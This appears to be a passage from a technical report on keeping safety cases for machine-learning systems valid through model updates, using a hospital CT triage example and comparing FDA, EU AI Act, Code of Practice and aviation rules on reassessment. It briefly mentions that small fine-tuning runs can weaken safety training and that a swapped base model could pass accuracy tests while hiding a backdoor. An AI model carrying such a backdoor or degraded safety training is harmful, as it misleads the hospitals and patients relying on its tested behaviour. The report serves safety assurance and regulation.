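The developers first build the component and its initial safety case using AMLAS. They then review the case's assumptions, context and evidence to identify which changes in the world would invalidate the argument. For each change, they design a monitor that raises a trigger when it occurs. If the argument relies on a speech recogniser trained on adult voices, a monitor should detect children's voices. If the developers accept an object classifier with an accuracy of 0.87 because the car meets the object only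 once in ten hours, a monitor should count how often the classifier reports that object.

Monitoring is difficult when inputs are as complex as images, or when nobody knows the right answer at the time. Picardi and colleagues suggest several indirect checks:

- Sensors that normally agree can check each other. On a farming drone whose camera has six channels, a second channel might normally agree with three others 98% of the time, and a fall in that rate would suggest that conditions had changed.
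- A cheap sensor can measure a condition that is known to affect accuracy. A moisture sensor can detect fog in which a road-sign classifier becomes unreliable.
- Physical facts can expose errors. A pedestrian cannot vanish between two video frames, and a 30 mph sign on a British motorway is probably a false detection.
- Frequent emergency stops, or frequent handovers to the driver, can give warning before an accident happens.

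The hospital has an advantage over a car because a radiologist eventually reads every scan, so the hospital can count real misses. But the count is slow to reveal a rise in the miss rate. Suppose 100 dangerous scans arrive each month, the system normally misses 0.7% of them, and the trigger is four misses in one month. A false trigger would occur about once in 15 years. If the miss rate rose to 3%, the chance of a trigger in any month would be only 35%. Detection would take almost three months on average, and by then the system would have missed six or seven more dangerous scans than usual. A check on the scanner type recorded in each file would detect a new scanner on its first day, but it could not show whether the models read its scans less accurately.

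The next stage, change analysis, starts when a monitor raises a trigger or a developer wants to improve the model. A team that understands both the safety case and the monitor's purpose assesses the effect and writes a change impact report. Picardi and colleagues do not expect anyone to automate this judgement. The team may find that the safety case still holds, or that restricting how people use the system is enough to deal with the problem. Otherwise it retrains the model.

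If the hospital buys a new type of scanner, the quickest response is to exclude that scanner's scans from the software's ordering and rely on the timer for them. The hospital then only has to narrow the scope of its safety case. This is sensible if the scanner produces 5% of all scans, but if it produces 60%, the restriction removes most of the software's benefit and retraining becomes worthwhile.

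In the final stage, redevelopment, the team retrains the model and repeats only the affected parts of AMLAS. It has to justify how it collected and labelled the new scans, but may not need new justification for the old scans or for layers it has kept fixed. It then updates the monitors to match the new assumptions, puts the system back into use and waits for the next trigger.

### How much partial reassessment can save

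According to Picardi and colleagues, current practice is to repeat all of AMLAS and write a new safety case after every retraining. They consider this disproportionate for small updates, but explain that it is done because nobody can predict how even a small change in the training data will affect a model.

This limits what partial reassessment can achieve. If the use has not changed, the hospital can keep its description of the hazards, its safety requirements and its records of the old data. But it has to repeat the final tests, as after any fine-tuning, and these are expensive because they need fresh labelled scans.

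Picardi and colleagues want the team to plan retraining and assurance together, so that the retraining method reduces the work of reassessment. For example, the team could leave the existing models unchanged and train separate ones for the new scanner. A simple program could read the scanner type from each file and choose the right set of models. The old test results would remain valid for the old scanners, and the hospital would only have to test the new models on the new scanner's images and check the program that chooses between the sets. However, the hospital would then have a second set of models to maintain.

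Picardi and colleagues leave three problems open. In complex environments, several conditions can change together, and it is hard to tell which combinations matter. There is no guidance on whether to collect new data, relabel old data or restrict use. Most seriously, they have no strategy for partly assuring a model that learns in increments, the case the idea was meant to address. They planned to develop one from AMLAS, but there seems to be no published trial of transfer assurance under that name.

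Related work has made progress on analysing changes. *Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components* (Carlan, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool for a pedestrian detector that works out how a change in the expected inputs affects the datasets and performance requirements, then recommends what to do. For robots, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) proposes running targeted tests after minor changes and re-evaluating the system when its core behaviour or physical capabilities change. With a trained model, however, a team may not know that a change is minor until it has run the broader tests.

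*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that an update may need only local reassessment if it preserves the component's interface contract, meaning what the rest of the system can rely on. Principled rules for this still have to be developed, according to the paper. The hospital's new model satisfies a contract about formats because it accepts the same scans and returns the same kind of score as the old one, but it could still double the number of false alarms. A useful contract would therefore have to include error rates for each kind of scan. For an ensemble, it would also have to limit how often the models fail together, which the supplier of a single model cannot promise.

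### Putting a new version into use

Several operational measures can limit the harm from a bad update, and some also provide evidence.

Fixing the version keeps claim 5 true, but it gives no protection if the patients or scanners change.

In shadow running, the new version processes live scans while the old one still orders the queue. No patient depends on the new version, and the hospital learns how it handles current scans and whether it is fast enough. In three months it would process about 300 dangerous scans that no developer had used, and the results would still support the 3% claim if it missed three of them. If the new and old versions disagree on 4% of dangerous scans, as in the earlier example of an update, radiologists would have about 12 disagreements to study. Shadow running cannot show how radiologists will react to the new flags, because they never see them. In a car, it also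 cannot show how the new version would handle situations created by its own decisions, because the old software is steering.

A gradual release does show how people react. The hospital might let the new version order 10% of the queue at first. This limits the number of patients affected, but evidence accumulates slowly. If that group includes about 10 dangerous scans a month, a system that misses 5% of them would have a 60% chance of missing none in the first month. A first month without a miss is therefore a poor reason to extend the release to everyone. The method still guards against sudden, obvious failures. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the CrowdStrike crash, in which a faulty update to security software disabled computers around the world, as a reminder that the way a supplier distributes updates is itself a risk.

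Rollback, or returning to the old version, limits how long a fault lasts, but only after someone has noticed it, so its value depends on the monitors. The hospital must keep the old models with their cut-offs and image-preparation software, and it should practise the switch. It also has to check that the old safety case still applies. For example, if a new scanner arrived after the update, the old version has no test results for it. If the hospital uses a model through a provider's interface, rollback may be impossible because the provider has withdrawn the old version.

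Monitoring has to continue after the release is complete, because rare faults and slow changes in the patients will not appear in a trial of a few months.

### Safety cases that change with the system

Safety engineers traditionally treated a safety case as a document to finish before a system entered service. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023), a talk from NASA's Ames Research Center, summarises the traditional view that a safety argument was invalid to begin with if operation forces a change to it. That standard is reasonable for a braking system with a stable design, but not for a hospital that expects its models and patients to change and will therefore have to revise its argument regularly.

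A dynamic safety case is one that engineers keep up to date with operational data. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* introduced the idea with an example from aviation. Denney and colleagues are working on safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to the claims in the case. For the hospital, the indicator for claim 1 could be the monthly number of missed scans, and for claim 3 it could be the time radiologists take to open flagged scans.

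Software can do part of the updating. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024) describes a system that reruns the checks directly affected by a change, and rechecks the claims above them only if a result changes. This suits a proof, which either succeeds or fails. A model's test score nearly always changes slightly, so engineers would have to decide how much it can change and still count as the same result.

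*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) labels each claim with the estimated effort of renewing its evidence. When monitor logs or incident reports reopen a claim, tools repeat the checks that take little effort, and people handle complex or high-stakes claims. Effort alone is not a safe guide to what to automate, because an easily repeated check can still support a claim on which lives depend.

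Lee and colleagues extend these ideas to generative AI. They propose a program that builds a new version of the safety case after each round of testing, another that lets regulators or auditors check it, and a registry that stores the approved versions. They tried their approach on a government system for evaluating tenders.

*Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, a paper on robots that work beside people, describes practical applications as scarce. Automatic updating also creates a risk that a program will replace last month's miss rate with this month's and leave every claim marked as supported, while nobody checks whether the claims are still the right ones. For example, if radiologists began to treat unflagged scans as harmless, patients could be at greater risk even though all the numbers in the hospital's table might stay within their limits.

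### When a safety case becomes paperwork

The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, that was lost over Afghanistan in 2006. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) recounts the official review, in which Charles Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers and was essentially a paperwork exercise. He also concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss.

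Critics such as the safety researcher Nancy Leveson say that safety cases in general are prone to confirmation bias, because people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The pressure to do so is greater if they write the case after the design is complete, when finding the system unsafe would be expensive.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) makes a similar criticism of safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety policies, and the UK's AI Security Institute has published outlines of them. Feakins and colleagues object that this work focuses on the decision to release a finished model, and argues that the model is safe because tests have found nothing bad enough. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions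 engineers made throughout its design, and that tests are only one step in showing this. They warn that a case written at the end can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves what has already been decided.

This difficulty is especially severe for anyone who builds on a pretrained model, because somebody else made the early decisions. The hospital cannot influence how the seller trained the base model, but it can start its safety case before choosing a model and reject any whose seller will not supply the evidence required for the argument.

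The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence, because writing safety cases has bad effects on how they think. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. That is a fair description of good practice, but the Nimrod case shows that an organisation can produce a safety case without following that practice.

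The proposed remedies try to make looking for flaws part of writing the safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby have safety case authors write down "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim or a piece of evidence might be wrong, and either refute each one or accept it openly as a remaining risk. Hawkins has them look for challenges after every step of the argument and later submit the case to independent reviewers. In a worked example about an insulin pump, this search identifies an allergic reaction to the pump's materials as a hazard missing from the original list. Hawkins also advises keeping a record of answered challenges so that later readers can see what the authors considered.

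One useful doubt for the hospital is that all three models may have learned the same labelling errors, and that the radiologists who labelled the test scans made those errors too. Claim 1 would then look better supported than it is. An independent panel could check this by relabelling a sample of the test scans. Before seeing the panel's results, the hospital should decide how many corrections would make it withdraw the claim.

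These methods are plausible, but the papers do not show that they lead to safer systems. Hawkins has so far illustrated the full process only on the simplified pump and plans trials on more complex systems with independent developers.

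## Which model changes regulators require to be assessed again

The hospital can decide for itself which parts of its safety case to redo after a change, but regulators decide whether an approved product needs a new assessment before it can stay on the market. Their rules differ on which changes require one. This section applies those rules to one example. The maker of an approved CT triage product replaces its base model with a newer one from the same supplier, repeats the fine-tuning and sends the new version to hospitals. The product still flags the same conditions, in the same kinds of patient, for the same radiologists.

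### US medical devices and changes agreed in advance

Most devices of this kind reach the US market through the FDA's 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The maker has to file again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change in intended use. The maker decides whether a change meets these criteria, and records its reasons if it decides not to file. A new base model can alter any answer the product gives, so the maker in the test case would find it hard to justify not filing.

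A predetermined change control plan lets a maker avoid repeated filings. The maker submits the plan with the device, and the FDA authorises both together. Later the maker can carry out the changes in the plan without a new submission, provided that it follows the plan and the intended use stays the same. The guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024 describes three main parts:

- The permitted changes, in enough detail for the FDA to judge each one.
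- A test protocol, which covers how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate the result against criteria set in advance, and release the update.
- An impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

A plan for the test case would have to describe a base model that may not exist yet. If the plan covers "any newer version from our supplier", the FDA has almost nothing to judge. A plan limited to "a newer version with the same architecture and size, fine-tuned on the same scans" is more credible, but the supplier's next release may not fit that description. The plan's value therefore depends mostly on the test protocol.

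A weak protocol could let a much worse model through. If a protocol for Aidoc's product reused its 80% sensitivity threshold for later versions, a replacement that missed one spleen injury in ten could pass, even though the version in the study missed only one in 140.

It is safer to run both versions on the same scans and require the new one to be at most slightly worse. Suppose the versions are equally sensitive, but on 4% of dangerous scans only one of them catches the condition. The maker then needs about 620 dangerous scans to have an 80% chance of ruling out, at the 5% level, a fall in sensitivity of more than two percentage points. For a limit of one point, it needs about 2,500.

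The maker also has to choose which earlier version to compare each update with. If it compares each update only with the previous version, small losses can pass individually and add up. Eight updates that each lose half a percentage point would take sensitivity from 95% to 91%. Comparing every update with the version that the FDA reviewed would reveal the total loss.

Aidoc has no authorised change control plan for the product the FDA cleared in January 2026. The entry for such a plan is "No" in the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* record for the device, K252970. To replace the locked foundation model, Aidoc would have to apply the ordinary rule on significant changes.

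### How few devices have a plan

Most AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorises have no authorised predetermined change control plan (PCCP). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports on a research letter in JAMA Health Forum by Patryk Dabek and colleagues. They found that only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had such a plan.

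| Element | Share of the 43 plans that reported it |
|---|---|
| List of changes | 90% |
| Protocol for making and testing them | 83% |
| Plan for notifying users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

More than a quarter of the plans reported no impact assessment. The researchers worked from FDA databases, so some of the missing elements may exist in documents that are unavailable to the public and to hospitals deciding whether to trust an update.

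For 70% of the devices with a notification plan, manufacturers relied on changes to the label or the instructions for use, sometimes alongside other methods. They notified users in the software's interface for only 33% of these devices and wrote to them directly for 30%. A revised instruction manual is a poor way to warn radiologists that the base model has been swapped, because they need to know on the day it changes.

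Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and suspect unidentified barriers. Timing may be part of the explanation, because the final guidance appeared only near the end of the second of the three years. Some makers may also not intend to change their models, so the 5.4% figure doesn't measure how many of the makers who need a plan have one. Still, most makers who want to replace a base model will have to consider a new submission, which gives them a reason to delay improvements as well as risky changes.

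### What the EU counts as a substantial modification

Under the EU's AI Act, an approved high-risk system becomes a new system, and needs a new assessment, after a "substantial modification". As CERRE explains, a product that falls under certain EU safety laws is high-risk if those laws require a third party to assess it, which is the case for many medical devices. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* sets two conditions for a change to be substantial:

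- The provider (the company or body responsible for the system) did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements.
- The change affects compliance with those requirements, or alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

The requirements include risk management, data governance, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. In the test case the purpose stays the same, so the swap needs a new assessment only if the maker did not plan it and it affects compliance.

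The Act is not entirely consistent about how certain that effect must be. Article 3 requires that compliance "is affected", whereas Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to a change that "may affect" it, such as a new operating system. Under the recital's wording, almost any unplanned swap would count, because nobody can rule out an effect before testing. Under the article's wording, the maker could test the new version first and treat the swap as routine if it still meets every requirement. Only the articles are binding, but courts use recitals to interpret them.

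The idea comes from older EU product law, which the Commission explains in its *Blue Guide*. According to CERRE's summary of the guide, a changed product counts as new if its performance, purpose or type has changed in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and the hazard is of a different kind or the risk has increased. Average accuracy is not enough to apply this test, because an update can reduce the total number of misses and still introduce new ones of a more dangerous kind.

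For a new assessment, the *Blue Guide* lets a maker reuse tests and documents on aspects that the change has not affected, much as change impact analysis does. In the test case, the maker could reuse its records of the scans and labels, but would have to repeat the accuracy tests.

Another CERRE example, a hiring system that ranks job applicants, shows how unclear the boundary is between routine and substantial changes. The employer might retrain the system on the latest twelve months of applications, or lower the shortlist cut-off on the vendor's settings page. The vendor might replace the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version that significantly changes the system's accuracy. CERRE does not classify these changes as routine or substantial, and asks for official guidance that would. Several changes may also happen at once, since a new base model often needs a new cut-off.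 Those two changes should be assessed together, because applicants experience only their combined effect.

### Planned changes and missing guidance

A maker can prepare for a model swap by including it in the first assessment. For systems that continue to learn after release, the 2024 wording of Article 43 exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented. A locked model that the maker replaces once a year does not obviously qualify. The maker would have to rely instead on Article 3, which excludes any change that the initial assessment foresaw. The EU has since amended Article 43, so the maker should check the current wording before relying on the exemption.

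As CERRE points out, providers therefore have a strategic choice about how broad to make the initial assessment. A broader assessment covers more future changes, but the assessor knows less about each one. This is riskier when no outsider is involved. Under Article 43, the providers of most systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, including hiring systems, assess their own compliance, so they could write a generous plan for future model swaps and approve it themselves. Medical device makers, by contrast, have to persuade the FDA in the US and normally need an outside body's assessment in the EU.

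Official guidance could set limits on such plans. *Article 96* obliges the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, but sets no deadline. The Commission listed them among its planned guidelines in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. CERRE still described them as forthcoming in June 2026, and they do not seem to have appeared since. CERRE suggests that they should include worked examples of changes that count as substantial and changes that do not, as existing EU guidance on medical software does. It also recommends judging an update by whether it creates risks that the original assessment did not anticipate, as in draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products.

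Technical standards are also late, which makes it harder to tell whether swapping a model has affected compliance. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), standards bodies missed two deadlines and had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. A maker can measure, for example, that its new version misses 1% more scans, but it has no finished EU standard for judging whether that affects compliance.

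The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, cites the late standards as one reason for the change. The rules for listed uses such as hiring now apply from 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices apply from 2 August 2028.

These dates could affect when makers update their products. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the high-risk rules will cover a system already in service on the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A triage product on sale in early 2028 could therefore stay outside these rules while its maker kept the old base model, but replacing that model might bring the product under them. To avoid this, a maker might replace the model before the relevant date or keep an inferior one for years.

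### Who has to arrange the new assessment

If the product's maker swaps the base model, it remains the provider and is responsible for any new assessment. If a hospital replaces the base model itself and the change is substantial, Article 25 makes the hospital the provider of the modified system. Article 43 requires the new assessment even if the hospital never supplies the system to anyone else. The hospital in the running example would be a provider from the start, because it builds its system and puts it into service under its own name.

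The original maker is then no longer the provider of the modified system, but it has to help the new provider. Since the Omnibus, this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing.

The provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. This does not apply to suppliers who publish components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose model. If the hospital downloaded a specialised CT network under such a licence, it would have no right to help from the publisher.

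Article 25 does not specifically mention notice of updates, so a maker should require it in the agreement with the supplier. If a supplier changes a model behind its interface without telling anyone, the maker could be selling a substantially modified system without knowing it.

### The one-third criterion for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models, that apply whether or not anyone uses the models in a high-risk system. Under these rules, a company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider itself. The European Commission's guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models (2025) base this on training compute, the number of calculations that training takes. A company presumably becomes a provider if its modification uses at least a third of the compute used to train the original model.

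This criterion serves a different purpose from the rule on substantial modification. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, a guide by compliance professionals (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025), explains that the new provider's duties cover only the modification and consist mainly of technical documentation and summaries. Providers of models with systemic risk, the most capable ones, have heavier duties. For most models, then, crossing the threshold does not require anyone to test the safety of a product built on them.

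Ordinary fine-tuning comes nowhere near a third. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Consider a language model with 7 billion parameters whose original training took 10²³ operations, about the level at which the guidelines start to treat a model as general-purpose. The threshold is 3.3 × 10²² operations. Fine-tuning the model once on 9,000 examples of 500 tokens each takes

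6 × 7 billion × 9,000 × 500 = 1.9 × 10¹⁷ operations,

which is about 176,000 times less. Yet fine-tuning on that many examples was enough to weaken safety training in the experiments described earlier.

Endal and colleagues themselves object that a modification can need little compute and still substantially change a model's behaviour and risks. They add that a company modifying a model may not know how much compute the original training took. Conversely, further training of the same model on about 800 billion tokens of harmless text would cross the threshold even if the model's behaviour hardly changed.

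The Commission acknowledges that its threshold has limitations and calls it only indicative. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so a small fine-tuning run could in principle qualify. But the Commission expects few companies that modify models to become providers, and a company far below the one-third threshold will probably assume it isn't one. Endal and colleagues describe a more cautious approach, in which the company documents every adaptation anyway. This adds little work for a company that already needs the same records for its safety case.

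In the test case, the maker's fine-tuning would use far too little compute to make the maker the provider of a general-purpose model. The model swap could still be a substantial modification of the triage product, so the maker cannot use the low compute to argue that the product needs no new assessment.

### Models "similarly safe or safer" than an assessed one

The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) includes a rule based on comparison. The Code's safety chapter is for developers of models with systemic risk. European Parliament Research notes that, unlike following a harmonised standard, following the Code does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

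The Code allows a developer to do less work on a new model if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, normally one that has already been through the full risk assessment. In particular, the developer does not need outside evaluators for the risk in question. It has to make the comparison separately for each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons, and several conditions apply:

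- The developer knows the reference model well, including its architecture, capabilities and safeguards, and has no good reason to think its risks unacceptable.
- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model, apart from negligible differences, on quick benchmarks relevant to the risk.
- The developer knows of no other difference between the models that is likely to increase the risk.

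Because of the condition on scores, the rule suits a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model better than a major upgrade. A lower score is reasonable evidence of lower risk from dangerous knowledge, but it is weaker evidence about how a model tends to behave, since a less capable model can comply with harmful requests more often. The condition on other known differences is meant to cover this, but a developer that runs only the quick benchmarks may miss such a difference.

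The Code helps very little with the test case because the comparison it covers concerns systemic risks. The supplier of a large general-purpose base model might correctly conclude that its new version is no more useful for making weapons than the old one, but that doesn't show how many small bleeds the triage product will miss. The product's maker still has to compare its own two versions on scans.

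### Aircraft

Mayer Brown explains that the AI Act mostly leaves civil aviation to the sector's own laws, which have to incorporate the AI requirements. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, has proposed detailed specifications for this in its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. They respond to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and start with the areas of aviation that the Act identifies, though EASA hopes to extend the framework to others later. The notice is a consultation document, so a manufacturer cannot treat it as an approved way to certify a model.

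The EU's aviation certification rules, known as Part 21, classify every design change as minor or major. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Otherwise it is major and needs a more demanding approval. If a manufacturer replaced the base model in a camera system that detects runways, the system would make different errors, so the manufacturer would need strong test results to classify the change as minor.

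EASA's non-binding 2024 concept paper on machine learning advises applicants who reuse a trained model to check that its intended behaviour, operating conditions and performance match the new application.

EUROCAE and SAE, two organisations that write aviation standards, have also worked on a joint standard for developing machine-learning components, ED-324/ARP6983. Its drafts concentrate on models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in operation, which excludes models that keep learning in flight. Replacing the base model fits this approach better, because the result is a new design that the developer trains, tests and freezes before use.

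### What each kind of rule can miss

The rules rely on three kinds of test: what the system is for, how it behaves and how much compute went into changing it.

| Rule | What decides | Result in the test case |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, ordinary rule | Possible effect on safety or effectiveness; intended use | Probably a new submission |
| FDA, change control plan | Whether the plan covers the change and the new version passes the agreed tests | No new submission if it does |
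| AI Act, substantial modification | Whether the provider planned the change; effect on compliance; intended purpose | A new assessment if the swap was unplanned and affects compliance |
| AI Act, one-third criterion | Mainly compute | The maker does not become a model provider |
| Code of Practice | Benchmark scores and known differences, for each systemic risk | Possibly less work for the base model's developer, none saved for the maker |
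| Part 21 (for a comparable aircraft system) | Appreciable effect on airworthiness | Probably a major change |

A rule that considered only intended purpose would not catch the test case, because the label stays the same while every answer may change. But purpose matters when only the use changes. If a hospital starts using the triage software to move unflagged scans to the back of the queue, each missed finding does more harm, although the miss rate is the same and nobody has used compute to modify the model. Of the three tests, only the one for purpose would detect this change.

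Behavioural tests are the most relevant to a base model swap, but they cover only what someone chose to measure. A new base model could pass every accuracy test in a change control plan and still contain a backdoor or perform worse than the old one on a rare type of scan.

Compute is easy to estimate before training starts and harder to dispute than a claim about safety, so it is a reasonable way to identify companies that are in effect building a new general-purpose model. But low compute is a bad reason to skip testing, because a small training run can do a lot of damage.

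Each of these rules also covers only one product or model at a time. In CERRE's example of four linked hospital systems, a planned update to the first can make the third perform worse, although neither has undergone a substantial modification. CERRE asks how the law should assign responsibility for such a chain. Until the law is clear, the hospital may be the only party able to test the systems together.
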